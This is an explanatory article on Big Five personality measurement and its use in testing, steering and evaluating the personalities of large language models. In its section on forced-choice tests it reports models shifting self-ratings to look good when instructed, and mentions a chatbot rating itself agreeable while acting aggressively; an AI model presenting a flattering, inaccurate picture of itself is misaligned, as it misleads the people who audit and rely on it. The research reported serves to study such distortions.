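# Big Five personality in language models: measuring traits, steering them and letting them adapt to context

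## What are the Big Five, and how does psychology measure a trait?

The Big Five are five broad traits on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait here is a tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way that persists over time and across situations. Psychologists measure the five with questionnaires, called inventories, made of short statements. The Big Five is the dominant scheme in personality research, according to *The Five-Factor Model of Personality* (2020), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook.

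In recent years researchers have also given these inventories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. For example, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two of them to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Other researchers use the traits to set how a model comes across, and some build systems whose expressed personality changes during a conversation. All of this work takes its concepts and most of its statistical methods from research on people.

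### From dictionary words to five factors

Psychologists derived the five traits from words in dictionaries rather than from a theory of the mind. They started from the lexical hypothesis, which holds that if a difference between people matters in daily life, speakers will eventually have a word for it. A dictionary should therefore contain words for most of the differences worth measuring.

*Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes how psychologists collected and narrowed down the English words for personality. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Allport later called the result "a semantic nightmare". They sorted the terms into traits (sociable, aggressive), temporary states and moods (afraid, elated), judgments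 of a person's worth (excellent, irritating), and a remainder of physical features, talents and doubtful cases. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced about 4,500 of the trait words to 35 variables, mainly because factor analysis of a larger set was impractical at the time.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that reduces a long list of words to a few dimensions. Suppose several hundred people are rated on every word. Those rated high on "talkative" tend to be rated high on "outgoing" and low on "quiet", but these ratings do little to predict who is organized. A correlation measures each such relationship on a scale from −1 (one rating rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (they rise and fall exactly together). Factor analysis finds a small number of dimensions, or factors, that would roughly reproduce the table of all the correlations. Each word gets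 a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related. In one sample of 280 adults, each rated by ten psychologists, "talkative" had a loading of 0.85 on the extraversion factor and "quiet" had a loading of −0.83.

Cattell believed he had found 12 factors. Other researchers reanalysed his data and could not confirm them, and one pair blamed clerical errors. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal re-examined correlations from eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981, using "Big" to mean that each factor was very broad.

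Much of the early evidence for the five factors rested on Cattell's 35 variables, so the factors might have been an accident of his selection. Goldberg tested this by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. The same five factors appeared, and they changed little when he allowed for more than five. A second study with 475 common adjectives found nearly the same structure in self-ratings and peer ratings. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, meanwhile, worked from questionnaires. Their NEO inventory covered neuroticism, extraversion and openness. In 1983 they noticed that these closely matched three of the lexical factors, and they added scales for the other two.

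John and colleagues conclude that the five-factor structure replicates well in Germanic languages but that the evidence from non-Western languages is more complicated. Openness is the weakest of the five. In Dutch, for example, the corresponding factor has more to do with rebelliousness than with intellect. Two Italian teams started from the same Italian vocabulary but found different factors. Some reanalyses add a sixth factor, honesty-humility, and solutions with only two or three factors are often more robust than those with five. So the evidence does not show that human personality has exactly five parts, and the Big Five are probably best treated as one useful level of detail.

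### The five traits

The table gives typical adjectives for each end of each trait, with one item from the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that John and two other psychologists published in 1991. The adjectives come from the lists in John and colleagues.

| Trait | High end | Low end | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious, original, wide interests | commonplace, simple, narrow interests | "Has an active imagination" |
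| Conscientiousness | organized, thorough, efficient, reliable | careless, disorderly, forgetful | "Does a thorough job" |
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic, outgoing | quiet, reserved, shy, withdrawn | "Is talkative" |
| Agreeableness | sympathetic, kind, trusting, helpful | cold, unfriendly, quarrelsome, fault-finding | "Is helpful and unselfish with others" |
| Neuroticism | tense, anxious, moody, worrying | stable, calm, contented | "Worries a lot" |

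Some of the trait names are misleading. Agreeableness is about warmth, sympathy and trust, but John and colleagues complain that the word wrongly implies submissiveness, which is closer to introversion. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel negative emotions, not a diagnosis. Openness concerns a person's mental life (art, ideas, fantasy), though people outside psychology often take it to mean sociability.

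Each trait also includes several narrower ones, called facets. Extraversion, for example, includes sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Researchers don't always assign a facet to the same trait. Costa and McCrae count warmth as a facet of extraversion, while in the studies of adjectives it falls under agreeableness. Two inventories' "extraversion" scales can therefore measure slightly different mixtures of facets.

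### The inventories and how to score them

Research on language models often uses four inventories. One is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 items and takes a person about five minutes. Respondents complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who…" with each item and rate their agreement from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

The BFI-2, the successor to the Big Five Inventory, has 60 items, with 12 for each trait and four for each of 15 facets. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". There are also 30-item and 15-item versions, but the inventory's official page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, recommends the full form for most studies because it is more reliable and valid.

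The IPIP-NEO comes from the questionnaire tradition and is an open substitute for Costa and McCrae's commercial inventory. IPIP stands for International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of items. The questionnaire has 300 items, 60 per trait, and respondents rate how accurately each one describes them, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) introduced a 120-item form that still covers all thirty facets, so two papers that both report "IPIP-NEO scores" may have used different lengths.

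Each trait score is the average of the ratings on that trait's items, so on a five-point scale it lies between 1 and 5. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning they describe the low end of the trait. For example, "Tends to be quiet" belongs to the BFI's extraversion scale, but agreeing with it is a sign of low extraversion. The scorer subtracts the rating on a reverse-keyed item from 6 before averaging, so a 5 becomes a 1.

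Reverse-keyed items help correct for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing (or disagreeing) with statements whatever their content. A respondent who answers 4, "agree a little", to everything shows why they are needed. The BFI's openness scale has eight ordinary items and two reverse-keyed ones, so this person scores (8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6, or fairly open, even though the answers reveal nothing about openness. The BFI-2's openness scale has six items of each kind, so the same person scores (6 × 4 + 6 × 2) / 12 = 3.0, the midpoint. Soto and John balanced every scale in the BFI-2 for this reason. Balancing cancels the effect of acquiescence on the average, but this respondent's 3.0 still gives no information about how open they are.

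### A trait as a latent variable

Nobody can observe extraversion directly. A psychologist has a set of ratings and treats the trait as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that one infers from the pattern of several answers or acts. The simplest way to write this down is the one-factor model:

answer = loading × trait + error

Here the answer is the distance from the item's average rating, and the trait has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.) The loading is the same kind of number as in the factor analysis of adjectives. Error covers everything else that affects the rating, such as an unusual reading of the wording or a bad mood that morning.

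The important assumption is that the errors of different items are uncorrelated. The trait is then the only reason two items rise and fall together across people, and their covariance (a correlation before rescaling to run from −1 to 1) equals the product of their loadings. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. Equal loadings of about 0.71 fit this exactly, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Half the variance in each answer then comes from the trait and half from error. Inventories have many items because a single item measures a trait poorly.

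The equation can fit well even if it only summarizes which answers go together, so a good fit does not establish that extraversion is a real thing inside a person that causes the answers. John and colleagues take roughly this view, describing the Big Five as primarily descriptive rather than explanatory.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, versions or repetitions. For consistency across items the most widely known index is Cronbach's alpha. With k items,

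alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha compares the variance of people's total scores with the variance they would have if the items were unrelated. For the four items with variance 1 and covariances of 0.5, the variance of the total is the sum of the four variances plus the covariances, with each pair counted twice, which gives 4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. In this simple case, alpha is the share of the total score's variance that the trait accounts for, which is 8 of the 10 units. If the items were unrelated, the total variance would be 4 and alpha would be 0.

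John and colleagues report BFI alphas between 0.79 (agreeableness) and 0.87 (neuroticism) among 829 Berkeley undergraduates. Retesting measures consistency over time, which alpha does not. When people took the BFI again after three months, their two scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the trait.

Serapio-García and colleagues list two well-known weaknesses of alpha. First, it rises with the length of the test. Eight items with the same covariances of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.89, although no individual item has improved. Second, alpha presupposes that the items measure a single trait, so it cannot confirm that they do. If four of the eight items measure one trait and four measure an unrelated one, with covariances of 0.5 within each group and 0 between the groups, alpha is still 0.69, just short of the 0.70 that many researchers treat as acceptable. For this reason, they also compute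 McDonald's omega, an index that uses factor analysis to check whether the items form one factor.

### Validity and measurement invariance

People who flatter themselves in the same way on every item, and again three months later, get scores that are very reliable but wrong. Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and psychologists usually assess it in several parts.

Convergent validity means that a test correlates with other tests of the same trait. Among the Berkeley students, extraversion on the BFI correlated at 0.90 with extraversion on a list of adjectives.

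A test has discriminant validity if it correlates much less with tests of different traits than with tests of the same trait. In the same data, correlations across three inventories averaged 0.75 for the same trait and 0.19 for different traits.

A test has criterion validity when its scores relate to outcomes outside the test as theory predicts. For example, people who score high on conscientiousness get higher grades and do better at work, on average.

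Agreement with ratings by other people is stronger evidence for a personality inventory than agreement with a second inventory filled in by the same person, which may partly reflect that person's blind spots. The BFI does reasonably well by this measure. Self-ratings and the combined ratings of three peers correlated at 0.47 for conscientiousness and 0.67 for extraversion, with an average of 0.55 over the five traits.

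Even a valid test can fail when used to compare two groups. Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its latent variable in the same way in both groups, so that their scores can be compared. In the one-factor model, an item needs the same loading in each group, and for a comparison of averages, people with the same trait level must also give the same answer on average. John and colleagues give an example from research on German. "Temperamental" is a mark of neuroticism in English, but the similar-looking German word *temperamentvoll* means full of life and energy, and it belongs to extraversion. A researcher who treated the two words as equivalent could mistake extraversion in Germans for neuroticism.

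Researchers usually test for invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups and checking whether the fit gets worse when they force the loadings, and then the average answers, to be equal. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, which used data from 487 undergraduates and 500 other adults in Japan, invariance held across age and sex groups. That result justifies comparing those groups, but any other pair of groups needs its own test.

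### Differences between people, and single acts

The Big Five describe differences between people. The factors come from correlations across many respondents, and correlations require variation. If all 829 students had given identical answers, there would have been no factors to find and no alpha to compute. An extraversion score of 3.8 means little without other people's scores for comparison. The psychologist Srivastava argues that the Big Five are best understood as a model of what people want to know about one another, which fits their origin in everyday vocabulary.

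A trait score also isn't much use for predicting what a particular person will do on a particular occasion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on humans in which correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, the trait accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the behaviour (0.20 squared).

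This is roughly what one should expect of a broad trait. Any single act has many causes besides personality, and the level of a trait that someone expresses at one moment, which psychologists call a personality state, changes with the situation. Over many acts, these other influences partly cancel out. Suppose that 25 different acts each correlate at 0.20 with conscientiousness and have nothing else in common. Their total would correlate at about 0.71 with the trait. Real acts are never that independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the example shows how a trait can predict a grade average, which sums up years of behaviour, and still be nearly useless for predicting whether a student will hand in a particular essay on time.

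Broad traits cover more behaviour but describe it less precisely. John and colleagues compare this to the choice between calling something an animal, a fish or a guppy. Soto and John built narrower traits, called facets, into the BFI-2 partly because a narrow trait, such as organization, predicts closely matched outcomes better than a broad one does. Questions about a specific behaviour predict it better still. In people, a stated intention to do a particular thing correlates at around 0.47 with doing it, according to research cited by Kocielnik and colleagues.

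### Some terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by adding one token to the text and repeating the calculation.

A base model has only been pretrained, which means its developers have adjusted its weights, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, websites and code. It continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots are normally instruction-tuned.

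A prompt is the text that someone gives to a model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, often to set the model's role and manner. Users typically do not see it. Prompts change what a model writes without changing its weights.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. The model's earlier replies count towards it, so an answer to one questionnaire item can affect the answer to the next if both are in the same conversation.

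Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the rating "4" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the model picks "4" every time.

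## How is a personality test given to a language model?

The easiest way to test a language model is to paste a personality questionnaire into a chat window and ask for ratings. Researchers call the result a self-report, though the term doesn't imply that the model knows itself. A single self-report is hard to evaluate because statistics such as Cronbach's alpha need respondents who differ, and one model at temperature 0 will normally give the same answers every time.

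The earliest studies mostly reported scores and did little to check them. In 2022 Marilù Miotto and two colleagues gave GPT-3 a six-trait inventory, and Serapio-García and colleagues describe the pattern of its answers as inconsistent. The same year, *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions about the Big Five. *AI Psychometrics* gave the BFI to six English-language models and found "surprisingly homogeneous" profiles. In 2023 *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models* raised doubts about giving models these tests, pointing out that tests usually need careful adjustment to stay valid even across different groups of people.

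### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to create the missing variation. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Each prompt starts with an instruction to answer as a certain persona, meaning a character that a model is told or trained to express, and a short biography describes that persona. Then come a lead-in, one item from an inventory and a response scale. Here is one complete prompt in paraphrase:

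> Answer as the person described here would. Your favourite dish is mushroom ravioli. You never met your father, your mother works at a bank, and you work at an animal shelter. How accurately does the statement "You care more about cooperating than competing" describe you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)?

The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the five options as the next piece of text and record the most probable one, instead of having the model write a reply. If the probabilities of 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30, they record a 4, which doesn't show that 5 was a close second. They could read these probabilities directly only for Google's PaLM models. For the others, they used constrained decoding, in which software blocks all output except the permitted options. Neither method lets the model refuse or hedge.

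Each item goes into a fresh prompt, so no answer can influence a later one.

The researchers took 50 biographies from an existing dialogue dataset. Combining them with five lead-ins (such as "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the response scale gives 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent answers the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI and 75 items from other questionnaires, for a total of 523,750 ratings per model. The researchers can then pair each respondent's extraversion score on one inventory with the same respondent's score on another, as they would with people.

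The 1,250 respondents are based on only 50 biographies, each written in 25 wordings. The researchers judged this too little independent variation for a conventional factor analysis. Most of the biographies list hobbies, jobs and relatives, but a few state a trait outright ("I'm usually very shy", "People notice how organized I am"). High correlations across these respondents are therefore evidence that a model can play 50 described people consistently, but not evidence of what the model is like when nobody gives it a character.

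### Validity results for 18 models

The 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The most recent was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so all of them are now old.

A trait scale had to reach 0.70 on alpha, omega and a third index to count as reliable. GPT-4o's scales easily met this standard, with alphas of 0.95 to 0.97 on the IPIP-NEO. PaLM 62B, a base model with 62 billion weights, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, but its omegas were close to 1.00 for all five traits. This discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on a single index.

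For convergent and discriminant validity, Serapio-García and colleagues correlated the IPIP-NEO scores with the BFI scores. They wanted an average correlation of at least 0.60 for the same trait, and a gap of at least 0.40 between that figure and the average for different traits. The table gives the results for ten of the models. (Some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
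|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | yes | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | yes | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
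| GPT-4o | yes | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about Llama 2-Chat 70B. Its main summary gives 0.82 for the same trait and a gap of 0.39, which would put the model just under the cut-off.

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. The base models all had same-trait correlations near zero, and among the tuned models the larger ones generally did better. GPT-4o's same-trait correlation of 0.90 is higher than the 0.75 that the Berkeley students averaged across three inventories, but its correlation between different traits is also higher, at 0.42 compared with the students' 0.19. The comparison is rough because the inventories weren't all the same, but it suggests that GPT-4o's five scores are less distinct from one another than people's are.

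Differences in how well models follow instructions could explain much of this pattern. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to answer as a shelter worker, and a small tuned model may follow it only loosely. Serapio-García and colleagues note that validity improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and suspect the same mechanisms lie behind both. If so, a high score on these checks partly measures how well a model understands and follows a prompt.

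### What the criterion tests added

Two inventories could agree just because their items are near-paraphrases of each other. So the researchers also gave each simulated respondent 11 scales that measure something other than the Big Five, and checked whether the correlations resembled those found in people. They compared extraversion and neuroticism with positive and negative emotion, and agreeableness with four kinds of aggression, which should fall as agreeableness rises. Conscientiousness should correlate with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and openness with seeing oneself as creative.

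The larger tuned models mostly reproduced these relationships. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59). In the base model PaLM 62B, openness correlated negatively with creativity, although the correlation should be positive.

These results show that the scores don't just reflect similar wording in two inventories. They are still weaker evidence than a link to grades or job performance would be, because the criterion is another questionnaire, which the same model fills in with the same biography in the prompt. A model will pass if it has learned from its training text that imaginative people tend to call themselves creative. The researchers recognized this problem and also compared the scores with social media posts that the models wrote. Serapio-García warned more bluntly in Cambridge Judge Business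 School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can rate itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks, even with the same prompts.

### Written answers and whole questionnaires

Many researchers let the model write its rating instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to each rating, because most people use chatbots by reading what they write. The two methods can disagree. For example, a model that would write "My answer is 4" gives most of its first-token probability to "My", and the most probable digit at that position may not be 4.

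Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting survey answers from 10 open-weight models. The models had to predict how real people had answered political surveys, so the results may not carry over to personality tests. The researchers presented the response options in full or as letters, and in the original or reversed order, and measured how often a model's choice stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, reading the answer from the first token's probabilities scored 0.27 in the largest models. Making the model write one of the permitted options scored 0.74. Letting it write freely, then having it classify its own text, scored 0.76 but took far more computation.

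When the model writes out its answers, the ratings vary from run to run at temperatures above 0, so researchers need to repeat the test and average the ratings. An answer may also be a refusal instead of a rating.

A researcher must also decide whether to ask one item at a time. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements: a new conversation for every question, all the questions in turn within one conversation, and all of them in a single prompt. The questionnaire was again a political survey, with 16 questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt brought the distribution of answers within demographic groups about 8 percent closer to the human data than separate conversations did, but hardly affected accuracy for individual people. The single prompt took about an hour and a half, compared with nearly three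 and a half hours for separate conversations and nine and a half for one long conversation. The best arrangement varied among smaller models.

For a personality inventory, the influence of earlier answers on later ones probably matters more than cost. If a model's context includes its own rating of 5 on "Is talkative", that rating is an obvious cue for how to answer "Is outgoing, sociable". This could raise alpha even if the model has no stable tendency outside that conversation. People filling in a questionnaire have the same cue, so the whole-questionnaire format is closer to the human procedure, but asking items separately is the harder test of consistency.

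### Forced choice

A respondent using a rating scale can agree with every flattering statement. In a forced-choice test, the respondent sees two statements at once and judges which is more accurate. For example, "I have a vivid imagination" and "I am always prepared" both sound good, but a respondent who has to choose between them can't fully claim both.

Scoring is less straightforward than averaging ratings. Suppose every choice earns one point for the trait of the chosen statement. Thirty pairs then always hand out 30 points, so nobody can score high on all five traits, and two respondents with very different overall levels can get identical scores. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoid this with a statistical model of the comparison:

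preference for the right-hand statement = (weight × trait on the right − weight × trait on the left) / √2

The weights resemble loadings and are negative for reverse-keyed statements. Respondents answer on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", and a larger preference makes answers towards the right end more likely. The researchers use 30 such answers to estimate trait levels that they can compare across respondents.

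One study compared ordinary rating scales with pairs of equally desirable statements on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known trait levels, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On the rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in the flattering direction in every model, for a total of 45 shifts. With the paired statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

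However, the estimated traits correlated less strongly with those the researchers had assigned when the model chose between matched pairs than when it used rating scales, though most correlations stayed at or above 0.50. This may be partly because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues still see a use for rating scales for checking how well a model plays an assigned persona, but prefer matched pairs for audits, where a model might favour answers that look good.

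### Scenarios instead of self-descriptions

Another option is to have a model choose what to do in a described situation instead of asking it about itself. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, called TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* TRAIT covers the Big Five and three socially undesirable traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The researchers started with 71 items from two human questionnaires and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions. They combined each description with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, which gave 8,000 questions.

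One extraversion question began as the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable." It became a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, and then a scenario. In the scenario, a user takes walks to clear their head, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful, and the question is what the user should do. The two extraverted options are to keep the social walks or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The two introverted options are to walk alone or take up a quiet hobby. In a sample of 200 questions, two psychology professionals correctly identified which options showed a high or low level of the trait 97.5 percent of the time.

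This format reduced refusals. Eight models, most of them small, refused 53.9 percent of BFI items when they could write freely, but only 3.1 percent of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 62.0 percent of BFI answers and 33.5 percent of TRAIT answers. Rewording the questions changed similar shares of answers on both tests, 22.9 percent on the BFI and 24.5 percent on TRAIT.

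Researchers still use TRAIT, for example in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), but its scenarios don't isolate traits as well as their labels imply. In the walking example, a model could recommend solitude because the user wants peace, which is good advice and has little to do with introversion. The situation clearly matters a lot, since for extraversion the models split their choices two to three across the five versions of the same description in 53.1 percent of cases.

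### Ratings of free text

Finally, researchers can have a model write something and ask people, or a program trained to classify text, to judge the model's personality from it. This measures how the model comes across to a reader, which is arguably what matters most for a chatbot. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that a chatbot's self-report may not match how people perceive it.

When a person or a classifier judges a model's personality from its writing, the result depends on the judge as well as the text. In *PersonaLLM* (2023), models with assigned personalities took the BFI and wrote stories. Human readers identified some traits with up to 80 percent accuracy, but did significantly worse when they knew that an AI had written the stories. Classifiers don't have this problem, but researchers normally develop them on text by people, so they need to check the classifiers' accuracy on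 text by models separately.

### The default profile

In the procedure of Serapio-García and colleagues, the model is always given a biography. To study a model's default persona, the character it expresses when nobody asks for another, researchers have to leave the biography out. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* did this with three OpenAI models, giving each the BFI 20 times. The table compares the models' average scores with published data on people.

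| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, about 1.1 below it on neuroticism, and about average on extraversion. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected how much the scores varied between runs but left the averages almost the same.

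*Personality expression and perception in large language models and humans*, by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff (*Scientific Reports*, November 2026), found a similar profile in a wider set of models. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, the study compared 70 people with seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3. The people and the models all filled in questionnaires in German and answered open questions about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Each model did this ten times, so there were 70 texts by models and 70 by people.

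The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable across repetitions and described a more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable respondent than the human answers did. Ten human raters then judged the open answers and tended to score the models' texts higher on every trait in the study, especially emotional stability. The default profile is therefore unlikely to come only from the use of rating scales, although the open answers were still self-descriptions. The raters could also tell human from AI texts 83 percent of the time, so their ideas about chatbots may have influenced their ratings. The 70 AI texts came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than 70 texts from 70 people are about people.

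Other evidence suggests that most models share this profile. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. Serapio-García and colleagues saw the same shift in Llama 2 and Mixtral, even when the prompt included biographies. The default profile therefore probably comes from instruction tuning.

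## Are a model's personality scores stable, and do they measure what they measure in people?

A default profile is an average, and it can mislead in two ways. The model may score differently each time it takes the test, or the test may not measure in a model what it measures in a person, even if the scores are stable. Papers that call personality scores "unreliable" often conflate these problems, although evidence about one is mostly no help in assessing the other.

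### Repeating the test

Models mostly give the same answers when the prompt is identical. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a persona and got no variation on most items, even at temperature 1. Scores varied somewhat more in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which used 20 BFI runs for the default profiles of three OpenAI models. The standard deviation of a trait score across runs was 0.11 to 0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.25 to 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.16 to 0.37 for GPT-5.

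People's scores also vary when they retake a test. BFI scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 from person to person, and John and colleagues found retest correlations of around 0.85 over three months, so one person's score typically varies by about 0.8 × √(1 − 0.85) = 0.31 around its average. GPT-4o is therefore roughly as repeatable as a person, although its 20 runs weren't separated by three months as the human tests were.

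Over longer periods, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less so, according to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a press release on the study *Personality testing of large language models*. Findings about models in general also conflict. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found models' scores highly volatile by human standards, but *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found coherent and relatively stable profiles. The results probably depend largely on whether researchers repeat a prompt or change it.

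### Changing the order, the wording and the context

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues changed the prompt in many ways that ideally wouldn't matter. Their test, PERSIST, collected more than two million answers to the BFI and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The abstract lists 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two versions of Claude.

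The researchers put the items in 250 random orders. In a separate test, they tried 100 paraphrases of each item. They compared an ordinary assistant persona with a teacher, a Buddhist monk and personas built from psychiatric diagnoses. They also turned step-by-step reasoning on and off, and kept or removed the model's earlier answers. The temperature was 0 except in the reasoning comparison, so random token choices can't explain the other differences.

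The main measure was the standard deviation of a single item's ratings across runs. It fell as models got larger, but stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion weights. A model that rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Trait scores can be steadier because they average several items. The average of nine items that each have a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a standard deviation of 0.1 if the items varied independently, but 0.3 if they all moved together.

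Item order affected the ratings only when earlier answers stayed in the context. At temperature 0 this must be true, because a model given one item at a time has no information about the order. The apparent instability under reordering therefore comes from earlier answers influencing later ones. Keeping those answers in the context made models under 50 billion parameters much less consistent but made the four larger models in that comparison more consistent. For the larger models, paraphrasing an item changed the ratings more than reordering the questionnaire did.

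Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The ratings varied about as much as before, so the human content of the original items can't be the only cause of the variation.

Reasoning usually increased the spread of the ratings. Yet the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also assigned higher probability to the ratings they gave when they reasoned first. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification in each run. A model that has just argued for a 4 will almost certainly answer 4, but in the next run it may argue for a 2. Some extra spread is unsurprising, because the reasoning comparison used a temperature of 0.6 and a reasoning model samples a long stretch of text before it gives a rating.

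Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". That conclusion goes well beyond their experiments. All the models they tested are variants of the transformer, so they could not compare it with other architectures. They measured questionnaire ratings rather than behaviour, a limitation they acknowledge. They also didn't give the reordered and paraphrased questionnaires to people, so we don't know how much people's ratings would have changed. Consistency also improved with model size, which counts against a fixed architectural limit, although they point out that larger models' scores lie closer to the ends of the scale and so have less room to vary.

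PERSIST shows that a single run of a questionnaire isn't enough. Steady ratings wouldn't be enough either, because a model's self-ratings can stay nearly the same while its writing changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters of high, moderate or low intensity through long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the average self-report for the high-intensity characters rose by 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of those characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described them.

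### Changing the language

Scores shift more when the questionnaire is in another language. *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, gave the BFI-2 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. Every model took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it in French, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. GPT-4o's average openness was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. The 0.71 gap is about one standard deviation in human scores and far more than GPT-4o's scores usually vary between runs in one language.

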